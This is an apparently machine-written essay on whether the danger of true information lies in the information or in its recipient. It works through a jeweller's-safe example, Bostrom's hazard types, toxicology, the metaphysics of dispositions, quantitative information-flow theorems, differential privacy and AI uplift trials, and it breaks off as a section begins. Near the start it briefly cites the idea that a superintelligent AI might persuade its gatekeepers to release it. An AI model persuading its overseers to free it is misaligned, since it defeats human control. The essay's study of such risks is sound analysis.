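# Whether hazard is a property of information or of its recipients and context

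## What is an information hazard, and where could the hazard lie?

An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that learning the truth can hurt people. Some are trivial, such as when a fan hears a football score before watching the recording, while others involve weapons.

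Most dangerous truths are harmless in most people's hands. A shop's alarm code, for example, is useless to nearly everyone but very useful to a few thieves. It is therefore unclear whether the danger is a property of the information, as toxicity seems to be a property of arsenic, or depends on who learns it, what else they know and own, what they want, and what stands in their way. The answer matters to anyone who runs an AI system that takes questions from the public. A list of topics to refuse could be enough if the danger lies in the information, but no such list can get every case right if the danger lies partly in the person who asks.

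In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the purest case of such a system, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, which they called an oracle. The design is attractive because people still decide what to do with each answer. The three researchers nevertheless judged an oracle potentially dangerous and granted that its answers may be dangerous in themselves. A plainer name for an oracle is an answerer, and anyone who learns one of its answers, by asking or second-hand, is a recipient.

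An AI that answers questions could be dangerous because it has aims of its own. Bostrom warned in 2011 that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might persuade its human gatekeepers to release it even if it could reach them only through a text interface. But someone could also use true answers from an honest AI with no aims of its own to hurt people. That danger would remain even if engineers solved every problem with the machine's motives.

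### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom excludes false information from the term, although it does plenty of harm, for instance when it persuades a patient that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also excludes orders, such as a dictator's command to invade, because the harm comes from the command rather than from anyone learning a fact.

An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm follows. A post for Convergence Analysis, a group concerned with existential risk, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. It suggests using "potential information hazard" for information that nobody has a specific reason to fear, because otherwise all of biology would be labelled an information hazard. The post also corrects the common misreading that an information hazard is information that harms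 the person who knows it. Spoilers do harm that person, but the cases that worry people most harm someone else.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Merely demonstrating that such a bomb works can also be an idea hazard, because it shows other countries that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a hint about which are potent saves a long search. Bostrom adds that hiding information can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

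Bostrom's examples repeatedly involve the recipient, although he does not ask where the hazard lies. An idea may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" requires, which implies that an unprepared one would need more. A pointer to a potent method helps only a person who is still searching. When a cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997 included a flickering explosion, ambulances took 685 children to hospital, while most viewers noticed nothing (Bostrom cautions that some of those with symptoms may have had epidemic hysteria). The hazard can also depend on what the other parties know. In some cases the danger lies in partial information, and the best response may be to release more.

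The hazard also depends on the possible victim. Bostrom suggests that the United States might do well to refrain from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do. The same weapon design would be far less of a threat in a world of paper files.

Bostrom also considers a wanted criminal whom the police can arrest if they learn where he is. Bostrom doesn't call this a risk, because the harm to the criminal is rightful, but he says it is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. The causal facts are the same for both parties, so whether the information is hazardous also depends on whose harm counts.

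Bostrom comes closest to a general statement when he describes Bob, who believes he must do whatever a certain scripture says. Unknown to Bob, the scripture says to drink sea water, so truthfully telling him what it says could kill him. Bostrom notes that this hazard is tightly bound to Bob's peculiar beliefs, but concedes that even the idea of a nuclear bomb is "a hazard only when coupled with a larger belief system", one that includes a good deal of physics. He still thinks it useful to separate the two cases, because Bob is harmed through a false belief and the bomb-maker succeeds through true ones, but in both cases the hazard depends on the recipient's other beliefs.

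### The combination of a safe

For example, a jeweller keeps the stock in a safe at the back of a shop. Someone asks an answerer for the combination, and the answerer gives the correct one.

Telling someone the combination to a jeweller's safe does good if the jeweller has forgotten it and asks, but if a thief asks, the jeweller may lose everything in the safe. The difference lies in the recipient's aims. Prior knowledge matters too, because a thief who already has the combination gains nothing from hearing it again, and a thief who has no idea which shop it belongs to gains very little. The outcome also depends on materials, in a broad sense, such as a way into the building, some tools and a van. Finally, it depends on defences, such as an alarm, a guard or a time lock that keeps the door shut until morning even if someone dials the right combination. Aims, knowledge, materials and defences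 together make up the context of an answer.

Information is one of several ingredients of a hazard, along with things like equipment and opportunity, and removing almost any one of them removes most of the danger. For example, a thief who has the combination to a safe, its address and a van still poses little danger if he cannot get past the guard. People can therefore disagree sharply about which ingredient was the dangerous one.

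Resetting the jeweller's safe makes the old number useless, but it also makes "this number opens the jeweller's safe" false, so that sentence is no longer information in Bostrom's sense. A defender of hazard as a property of information could reasonably say that the information changed. Hiring a guard is a better test of whether hazard depends on context, because the sentence stays true while the danger of telling a thief drops.

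### How much of the dispute is about words

In toxicology and product safety, a hazard is a source of harm, and risk arises when somebody comes into contact with it. *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, from the European Commission's Scientific Steering Committee, defined a hazard as the potential of a risk source to cause an adverse effect, and risk as the probability and severity of that effect following exposure. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* expresses risk as hazard times exposure. In this usage, a bottle of acid is just as hazardous in a locked cupboard as on a nursery floor, though the risk differs.

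Bostrom, by contrast, defines a hazard as a risk. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about the jeweller's combination, yet one could call it hazardous whoever hears it while the other says the hazard depends on the hearer. The vocabulary is unlikely to settle soon. In the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) gave up on a single agreed set of definitions as unrealistic and allowed for several perspectives.

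Their glossary does help with the translation. They count information among the possible hazards (their example is communication that causes panic), and they define a risk source as something that can lead to consequences "alone or in combination with other elements". One of the measures of risk they list is a product of three terms:

P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

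For the safe, the first term is the probability that the answerer gives out the combination. The second is the probability that it then reaches someone willing and able to use it. The third is the expected loss if it does. A guard lowers only the third term.

The chemists' formula fits this case imperfectly. A chemical usually does harm through one exposure, when it reaches a body. The combination does harm through two, because a thief must be exposed to the information and the jeweller must then be exposed to the thief. A human decision comes between them, and "exposure" in the formula has no obvious place for it.

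Even after everyone agrees on what the terms mean, a real disagreement remains about who should be given the information. Suppose one person thinks the answerer should refuse to give the combination to anyone, including the jeweller, because of what the combination is. Another person would tell the jeweller but refuse the thief.

### Poison as a model

Toxicity, the natural model for a danger that lies in the thing itself, also depends on who consumes the substance and how much. A bar of chocolate that a child eats without trouble can make a small dog seriously ill, and enough table salt will kill a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers analysing a word like "poisonous" first spell out the conditions and the effect, meaning what the substance must get into and what then happens.

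Chemists describe hazard as an intrinsic property, but they also consider what is exposed and to how much. The Swedish Chemicals Agency says that a chemical's hazard depends on its intrinsic properties, but its hazard assessment covers effects on "an organism, system, or population" and includes a dose-response assessment, which relates the size of the dose to the effect. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, also calls a hazard a set of inherent properties and adds that the harm depends on the degree of exposure. The product-safety definition also refers to the person affected. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, quotes European guidelines that define a hazard as an intrinsic property of a product that may injure the consumer who uses it.

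Regulators call a hazard "intrinsic" even when it is defined for a standard organism and a stated dose. The label on a bottle of arsenic can leave both out because its readers are all human, and humans react to arsenic in much the same way.

The shorthand carries over to information only if recipients are similarly alike. Recipients of a safe's combination plainly are not, since the expected loss ranges from nothing to the entire stock depending on who hears it. Recipients of knowledge that could help with weapons may be more alike. One way to find out is to run uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. Information also differs from poison in other ways. Hearing the same number twice does no further harm, unlike taking a second dose of arsenic. The harm from information can also depend on what the recipient intends, whereas poison acts on whoever swallows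 it.

### Keys, locks and cities

Metaphysicians have debated a version of this problem for decades. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm under certain conditions, which makes it what they call a disposition. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass is liable to break when something strikes it, even if it never breaks. Metaphysicians disagree about whether dispositions are intrinsic. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, so any perfect duplicate must share it. An extrinsic property depends on something outside the thing. Being a brother is extrinsic, for example, because it requires a sibling.

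Many philosophers have taken dispositions to be intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's version, on which two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature "are disposed alike". Jennifer McKitrick's "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003) argues against this view, starting from Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that has the power to open his front door. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself hasn't changed. McKitrick also describes a city that bombers could destroy until its inhabitants build an air defence system outside it that never misses. The city is then no longer vulnerable, although nothing within it has changed.

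The jeweller example is closely parallel. The combination corresponds to the key, and the guard corresponds to the air defence.

One reply is that the key never had a power over Shoemaker's door in particular. It had, and still has, the power to open locks of a certain type. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, goes further and argues that all dispositions are intrinsic. For Park, an object has a disposition if it would interact with another object in a certain way under some condition. Cyanide is disposed to kill people because of its own nature, and would be even if there were nobody to poison. The key keeps its power over the door because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. Park also rejects extrinsic dispositions on grounds of economy. Fitting a new lock changes nothing inside the key, so an extrinsic disposition would add a property to the world that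 explains nothing about why doors open.

This rescues the intrinsic view, but it also gives every key the power to open Shoemaker's door. If it is enough that a key would open the door given a suitable lock, every key qualifies, because somebody could fit a lock to match it. By the same test, every number of the right length is disposed to open the jeweller's safe. That may be good metaphysics, but it gives an answerer no way to tell the one number worth protecting from the millions that are not. Park treats the city in the same way, saying that it would be vulnerable if its defences were destroyed, which most people would take to mean that it is safe now.

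The encyclopedia concludes against the intrinsic thesis. McKitrick still defends extrinsic dispositions, arguing in the *Conclusion* of a later book that the evidence for them is comparable to the evidence for intrinsic ones.

A better reply accepts everything McKitrick says about keys, because an extrinsic disposition still belongs to its bearer. The power to open a door depends on the lock but is still a power of the key. Similarly, a suitcase's weight, another of her examples, depends on the gravity around it but still belongs to the suitcase. Someone who thinks that hazard belongs to information can say the same about the combination, which is hazardous because of facts about thieves and guards. People who argue about information hazards often move from the claim that hazard depends on the context to the claim that it is a property of the context, but the second does not follow from the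 first.

On this reply, hazard remains a property of the information. But if two answers can match word for word and differ in hazard, nobody can measure the hazard by reading the words, and a filter that sees only text cannot detect it.

### Three places to put the hazard

One view, which can be called the content view, is that hazard is a property of the information itself. A weapon blueprint contains what a builder needs even if nobody reads it. Readers differ in how much they can learn from the blueprint, but what they learn from it was already there. Bostrom's data hazards fit this view most easily, and Park's account of dispositions provides a metaphysics for it.

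Much AI safety work adopts the content view, at least as a working assumption. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two traditions. Safety engineers have long judged a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Researchers who study the safety of large language models typically look at questions that aren't tied to a specific application, such as whether the model will produce harmful content.

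According to the situation view, the hazard lies in the recipient and the circumstances. The best-known statement of this view for AI is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about an AI system's safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to get someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached, as many honest emails do. The attachment makes it an attack, and the model that drafted the text was not given the attachment. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biological weapons,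 where they say most of the questions a would-be attacker has to ask are ordinary questions about biology, and in disinformation. The disinformation example is the closest to Bostrom's subject because the information is true. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about 50 times the effect of false material. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading frame afterwards. They propose putting most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links, where attacks arrive.

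The argument makes two claims. The first is that the same output serves good and bad ends, and that the difference lies outside the output. The second is that the model has no way to distinguish these uses. This second claim depends on the information the model receives, so it could become false if the people who run the model checked who was asking. The first claim would still hold, and it is the one that bears on where hazard lies.

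Narayanan and Kapoor discount the danger of information about pathogens partly because it is already on the internet and the hard steps come later. This reasoning applies less well to a superintelligent system that answers questions, which could supply facts that are not on the internet and help with the later steps. The danger would still depend on context, but "they could have looked it up" would no longer be a reason to discount it.

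They concede that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is "intrinsically problematic regardless of what someone does with it", as is the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. They had first listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. They say that refusing all such images may still be sensible, because a blanket refusal has much smaller downsides there than refusing to write emails would. These exceptions support the content view less than they might seem to. With abuse material, the wrong is in making it at all, and copying protected text infringes somebody's rights. Neither works by giving a recipient a true belief that helps them do harm, so neither is an example of a true answer that is hazardous whoever hears it.

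Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say, since they don't call red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or model training useless. But his reply is about where to intervene, which can differ from where the hazard lies. For example, parents put a lock on the cupboard that holds the acid because of facts about toddlers.

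On the relation view, hazard holds between a piece of information, a recipient and a situation, and belongs to none of them alone. Lewis gave a model for this in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), crediting the philosopher C. B. Martin. Dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce a single response together. For example, a key is disposed to open a lock and the lock is disposed to yield to the key, and the joint result is that the door opens. It would be odd to locate the power in only one of them. The risk analysts' phrase about elements that act "in combination" expresses a similar idea.

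The relation view is practical because a relation can be summarised. Toxicologists fix the organism, vary the dose and publish a figure for the substance. Similarly, one could fix a reference recipient, such as a thief of ordinary skill who knows the address and owns the usual tools, and estimate how much the combination improves that thief's chances. The result looks like a property of the information, and people may describe it as one, provided they remember that it depends on the chosen recipient.

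The assessed hazard then depends largely on which recipient is assumed. The cautious choice is the worst case, but that recipient is hard to define. The answer is most useful to somebody who has everything else and lacks only this. A master safecracker gains little from hearing the combination because he can open the safe without it, and a beginner gains little because he cannot get past the front door. But for almost any fact, one can imagine a person who lacks only that fact. A thief who has all of the combination except its last number gains as much from that number as a thief who has none of it would gain from the whole combination. A standard built around the thief who lacks one number would require an answerer to refuse to give even a single number, such as "22".

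## What can be said about an answer's danger without knowing who receives it?

Any estimate of danger that relies on a reference recipient depends on who chose that recipient. Mathematicians have proved a few results that avoid this problem because they hold for every recipient. They show that some answers are at least as useful as others to everybody, and that there is a limit to how much a given answer can help anybody. Neither result accounts for what is at stake. A third shows that any useful release of data can become a disclosure to someone who already knows the right additional fact.

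Much of this work belongs to quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's output reveals about a secret.

### Prior, gain function and leakage

The theory describes a recipient by a prior and a gain function. The prior is the probabilities the recipient gives to the possible facts before hearing the answer. A thief who knows nothing about a safe gives every combination the same probability, while one who has watched the jeweller dial gives most of the probability to a few. The gain function is a table of what each possible action is worth to the recipient under each possible set of facts. For a thief with one attempt, the actions are the combinations he might dial, and the table has a 1 where the dialled combination is the right one and a 0 everywhere else.

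A recipient with prior π and gain function g takes the action with the highest expected gain. Without the answer, that recipient can therefore expect

V(π) = max over actions w of Σₓ π(x) · g(w, x)

where x runs over the possible facts. On hearing the answer, the recipient revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses again. The value of having the answer is the new best expected gain, averaged over the replies that might come. Leakage is the value with the answer divided by the value without it. Researchers usually report the base-2 logarithm, so that a factor of 4 appears as 2 bits.

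Together, the prior and the gain function can represent most of what this report calls context. The prior represents the recipient's knowledge. The gain function represents aims, materials and many defences, since it can reward a partly correct guess, penalise a wrong one or allow several attempts. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) note that the right gain function might vary with who "we" are and which adversary we face (*Posterior vulnerability and leakage*, a chapter of their textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow*).

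Earlier researchers mostly measured leaks with Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) objected that a measure of security should put an upper limit on an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try, which Shannon entropy does not do. Suppose a jeweller leaves a safe on its factory setting half the time and otherwise picks one of a million combinations at random. The entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for a secret drawn evenly from 2,000 values. But a thief who tries the factory setting first has a one in two chance of opening the safe, compared with a one in 2,000 chance of guessing the evenly drawn secret.

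### Three answers about a three-bit secret

Suppose the secret code to a safe is three binary digits, with all eight possible codes equally likely. Answer A gives digits 1 and 2, answer B gives digits 2 and 3, and answer C gives all three. The table shows each recipient's chance of opening the safe in one attempt, with the leakage in brackets.

| Recipient | No answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
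| Knows nothing | 1/8 | 1/2 (×4) | 1/2 (×4) | 1 (×8) |
| Already knows digits 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 (×1) | 1 (×2) | 1 (×2) |
| Has no safe to open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answer A quadruples one recipient's chances and does nothing for another who already has those digits. To someone with no safe to open, every answer is worth nothing. (Strictly, the leakage in the last row is zero divided by zero, but the gain from every answer is plainly zero.)

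The value of each answer to the thief also depends on the lock. If it allows two attempts, A is as good as C, because A leaves only two possibilities and he can try both. If a wrong attempt brings the police, and an arrest is three times as bad for him as opening the safe is good, A becomes worthless. It gives him even odds and an expected gain of 1/2 − 3/2 = −1, so he stays at home. C is then worth the whole contents of the safe to him.

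The leakage factor can mislead, even with such a simple secret. B's leakage is higher for the recipient who knows nothing (×4) than for the one who knows digits 1 and 2 (×2), but B raises the probability of success more for the one who knows two digits (by 1/2, against 3/8). The jeweller should care about the increase, because the expected loss is the probability of a theft multiplied by the value of what is in the safe.

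Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a more extreme case in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). A system holds 1,000 users' passwords of 10 bits each and reveals one randomly chosen user's password. For an adversary who wants the whole list, the chance of guessing it rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. If the adversary wants to get into any one account, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024, but only the second adversary has gained anything that matters. The difference between the chances before and after the leak separates these two cases, but it can miss other distinctions. It is about 30 percentage points both for a rise from one in a million to 30% and for a rise from 40% to 70%, though the first seems more alarming. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant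 only if both the factor and the difference are large.

For a single recipient, both measures rank answers in the same order, because both start from the same value without an answer. They can disagree only in comparisons between recipients, which an answerer deciding whom to tell would have to make.

### Blackwell's theorem

C is at least as good as A for every recipient, in the table or not, because a recipient of C can always ignore the third digit. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, which says that one experiment is more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every decision problem. Sherman and Stein then proved that this definition agrees with Blackwell's own method of comparison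 for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

Applied to answers, the theorem is that one answer is at least as useful as another to every recipient exactly when someone could produce the second by degrading the first, which means dropping detail or adding random noise without looking at the facts again. Kosenko (2021) writes this as B = ΓA, where A and B represent the first and second answers and the "garbling" matrix Γ lists the probabilities that each reply from A turns into each reply from B. The paper describes the resulting ranking as completely unambiguous.

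No recipient does better with a degraded version of an answer than with the original because, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, an observer can always throw information away but cannot restore lost information. The converse is more surprising, since it means that if an answer is not a degraded version of another, some recipient strictly prefers it to the other, however uninformative it looks.

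McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*, proved the corresponding result for leakage by constructing the recipient. They treat an answer as a table of probabilities, with a row for each possible fact and a column for each possible reply, and each table as a point in a space of many dimensions. All the degraded versions of one answer form a solid region with no dents, so a flat surface can separate that region from any answer outside it. The direction perpendicular to the surface is a list of numbers, one for each pair of fact and reply, which can be shifted and rescaled into a gain function. A recipient who has that gain function and initially thinks every fact equally likely gets strictly more from the answer outside the region than from any answer inside it.

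Whether A or B reveals more depends on the recipient. Someone who has narrowed the secret down to 000 or 100 learns all of it from A and nothing from B, while someone who has narrowed it down to 000 or 001 learns all of it from B and nothing from A. Neither answer is a degraded version of the other, so the theorem does not rank them. The ranking that doesn't depend on the recipient is therefore only partial. It places C above both A and B, but it does not cover most pairs of answers that anyone would want to compare, such as an alarm code and a guard's rota.

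The two recipients in that example differ only in what they know. When answers are noisy, recipients' aims also matter, separately from their knowledge. McIver and colleagues describe two noisy answers about a secret with three possible values. For recipients who want only to guess the secret in one attempt, the first answer never leaks more than the second, whatever they already know. But a recipient with a different aim can do better with the first.

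McIver and colleagues raise the fair question of whether the recipient in the proof resembles anyone real. They reply that it is prudent to assume as little as possible about an adversary, and that in one class of cases the recipient is just someone who wants to know whether the secret has a certain property. The appeal to prudence is more convincing for a designer of secure software than for an answerer, because an answerer that guards against every mathematically possible recipient will turn away many honest people.

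An answerer can still use the ranking to check whether a rule is consistent. A rule that allows C and blocks A protects nobody, because anyone who wants A can ask for C. But the ranking measures how useful an answer is to the recipient, not how dangerous it is. C is also more useful than A to a jeweller who has forgotten the combination. And an answer that helps a thief more doesn't always harm the victim more. A thief with two digits and a drill may wreck a safe that a thief with all three digits would have opened without damage.

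### The worst case over all recipients

Someone who knows nothing about the recipient can also ask how much an answer could help anybody at all. There is a simple upper limit. For each reply the answerer might give, take the highest probability of that reply under any of the possible facts, and add these up:

leakage ≤ Σᵧ maxₓ P(reply y | fact x)

This holds for every prior and for every gain function with no negative entries. Alvim and colleagues call it the Miracle Theorem, though the proof is short. The value of having the answer is

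Σᵧ max over actions w of Σₓ π(x) · P(y | x) · g(w, x)

Since no gain is negative, replacing each P(y | x) with its largest value over x for that reply can only raise the total. This largest value doesn't depend on x, so it moves outside the inner sum, leaving V(π), the recipient's best expected gain without the answer. Dividing by V(π) gives the bound.

If the reply involves no randomness, the bound is the number of possible replies, which is 4 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. The recipient who knows nothing reaches it in all three cases. For noisy replies, the bound is smaller than the number of possible replies. Alvim and colleagues use the example of a cancer test that gives a positive result for 90% of people with cancer and a negative result for 93% of people without it, so the bound is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. If only one person in 125 has cancer, someone who only wants to make the most likely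 diagnosis gains nothing from the test, because "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result. Someone who values finding a cancer 124 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy person gets the full factor of 1.83. In general, some recipient always attains the bound, according to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), which describes it as the most robust estimate of leakage.

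One yes-or-no answer can at most double anyone's expected gain, whoever they are and whatever they want. This guarantee weakens quickly with more answers because the factors multiply, so the bound after twenty answers is a factor of about a million.

The more serious weakness is that the bound doesn't depend on what the answer means. "Did it rain in Lisbon yesterday?" and "Is the jeweller's guard off sick tonight?" both have two possible replies, so both score 2, although the first answer is harmless to nearly everyone and the second could lead to the theft of the jeweller's entire stock. This happens because leakage is a ratio. Alvim and colleagues prove that multiplying every entry in a gain function by the same positive number leaves the leakage unchanged, so a recipient who stands to gain a million dollars scores the same as one who stands to gain a dollar.

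Using the difference instead of the factor would account for the stakes, but the difference has no upper limit, because one can always imagine a recipient with more to gain. Alvim and colleagues set a limit by assuming that any one action's payoff varies by at most 1 depending on the facts. A yes-or-no answer then adds at most 1/2. If no action's payoff could vary by more than $2 million, for example, the answer would be worth at most $1 million to anybody. The $2 million figure has to come from somewhere other than the text of the answer.

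Leakage is also an average over the possible replies, and one reply can reveal much more than the average. Suppose someone with no prior knowledge asks whether the three-digit binary secret is 000. Seven times in eight the reply is "no", which raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1/8 to 1/7. One time in eight it is "yes", which raises the chance to 1 and lets the person open the safe. The average leakage is a factor of 2, but a "yes" raises the chance by a factor of 8. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) includes results for a stricter measure based on a system's most revealing output.

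Refusing to reply whenever the truth is "yes" would not fix this, because anyone who knew the rule would understand the refusal as a "yes". In the mathematics of leakage, a refusal is one more possible reply. McIver and colleagues show that the labels on outputs make no difference to leakage, which depends only on how often each output occurs and what the recipient believes after seeing it. A filter that reads only the words of a reply is therefore checking labels that don't affect leakage.

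### A person's height

In all these examples, the recipient wants to know the secret that the answer is about. But an answer can also reveal things it doesn't state. Alvim and colleagues remark that someone's favourite dish may be fairly harmless information today but less so in future, because medical researchers keep finding links between diet and disease.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal for statistical databases: nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from the database that they could not learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this goal. Her example is a database that gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Suppose Terry Gross regards her exact height as highly sensitive, and someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average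 Lithuanian woman. That person learns little from this fact alone, but with the average they can work out her exact height, whether or not she is in the database.

The general proof, which Dwork credits to joint work with Moni Naor, uses the useful part of the release as a key. Users of a useful database must learn something from it that they could not have predicted. Suppose, to simplify, that they learn three random-looking digits, 101, and that the sensitive fact about somebody is 011. Comparing the two strings digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, gives 110, which serves as the side fact. On its own, 110 is useless, since every sensitive string is still as likely as before. But anyone who also has the release can compare 110 with 101 in the same way and recover 011. Dwork shows that, under some technical conditions, such a side fact exists for every useful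 way of releasing the data and every definition of a privacy breach, and that it lets an adversary succeed with a probability close to 1.

Cryptographers can achieve a goal much like Dalenius's for encrypted messages, but Dwork explains why databases are different. An encrypted message is useful to its addressee and useless to an eavesdropper because only the addressee has the key. No key separates a database's user from an adversary, and they may be the same person. An answerer that gives everyone the same reply has the same problem.

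The theorem shows that a dangerous side fact exists, but not that anyone is likely to have it. The side fact in the proof is artificial, and whoever constructs it has to know the database already. The height example shows that natural side facts are possible, but how common they are is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

Although side facts can change which secret leaks, Alvim and colleagues also found that an answer about one matter cannot leak more about another than the worst-case bound allows, whatever someone knows about how the two are connected. If the database rounds the average height so that only ten values are possible, the published figure cannot raise anyone's expected gain by more than a factor of 10, whether they want to learn Terry Gross's height or anything else.

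### How differential privacy responds

Dwork responded to the impossibility result by giving up on absolute guarantees and limiting the change that one person's data makes. A randomised way of answering questions gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of outputs,

P(output in S, given D₁) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D₂)

With ε = 0.1, for example, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. For a group of ten people, the maximum factor is e¹, or about 2.7. The protection weakens for larger groups by design, because the database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

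The usual method is to add random noise to the true result. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change one record could make. One record changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10. That would make a count of a dozen people useless but hardly affect a count of a million.

The definition does not mention what a recipient knows or wants, so the guarantee holds for every recipient. It can do so because it is much weaker than the guarantee Dalenius wanted. Someone with the side fact can still use the published average to work out Terry Gross's height, almost as accurately as before. Differential privacy guarantees only that her own record did not cause the disclosure, so she could not have prevented it by keeping her record out of the database. In Dwork's example, an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, and whether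 her record is in it does not significantly affect the decision.

Checking who uses the database would not have solved the problem either. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that protecting privacy in statistics remains difficult even with full control over who gets the information, where it flows and how they use it. An honest statistician who happens to know the side fact also learns Terry Gross's height.

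Judging a release by the difference it makes also works well for hazardous information, where it means comparing with the baseline, but adding noise works badly. Noise suits statistics because an average hardly depends on any one record, so noise can hide the record and leave the average nearly intact. The combination of a safe has no harmless part to preserve. The local version of differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before handing it over, shows the problem. *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) explains that this version is more stringent because the inequality has to hold between any two values the data could take. No reply is then more than e^ε times as probable under one fact as under another, so the worst-case bound on leakage is at most e^ε. An answerer that gave out the combination on these terms, with ε = 0.1, would improve the recipient's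 chances of opening the safe by no more than about 11%, whether the recipient was a thief or the jeweller.

### What the theorems leave out

These results concern a single decision-maker whose gain depends on the facts and their own choice. Publication also informs other people. A jeweller who hears that the combination is circulating can change it, so publication can alter the thief's gain function as well as his knowledge. Blackwell's theorem therefore does not guarantee that a more detailed answer still helps the thief once the jeweller has heard it.

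The theory also assumes that recipients reason well from their own priors, so an answer never lowers their expected gain. In Bostrom's example, Bob would drink sea water if he learned that his scripture told him to. The theory would count him as a beneficiary because, judged by his own beliefs, he is better off knowing what the scripture requires. Showing the harm would require calculating his expected gain from the true probabilities instead of his own.

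Another assumption is that recipients can work out everything that follows from what they know. McIver and colleagues illustrate the problem with a secret prime number p. One answer gives p², and another gives p multiplied by a slightly longer prime q. In the theory, both reveal p completely, because p² has only one positive square root and pq has only one pair of prime factors, the smaller being p. In practice, a computer can find the square root at once, but cryptographers assume that factoring the product of two large primes is infeasible. McIver and colleagues expect a weaker form of their theorem to hold for recipients with limited computing power, provided the degrading is itself quick to compute.

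This gap matters for a superintelligent answerer. Suppose a recipient already has the product pq and asks for p. The leakage is a factor of 1, meaning no gain, because an ideal reasoner would already have known p, but the actual recipient has gone from knowing nothing usable to knowing the secret. Many of the most valuable things such a system could tell people, and many of the most dangerous, may be conclusions that follow from public facts but that nobody has managed to draw. A calculation that treats the recipient as an ideal reasoner would count all of them as no gain.

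## How much does the danger change with what the recipient knows and owns?

Real people are not ideal reasoners, so only experiments can show how much an answer helps them. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI's answers with a group who don't, though that group can usually still use the internet. The second group's results are the baseline, and uplift is how much the answers raise people's chance of success above it. Most of these trials are about biology because governments and AI companies worry that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Participants usually work on harmless stand-ins.

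OpenAI and RAND, a research organisation, published two of the earliest trials in January 2024. Neither trial found a statistically significant improvement in people's plans for a biological attack, but both tested AI models that are now obsolete. Trials with newer models have found large gains in answering questions, but small and uncertain gains in laboratory work.

### Answering questions

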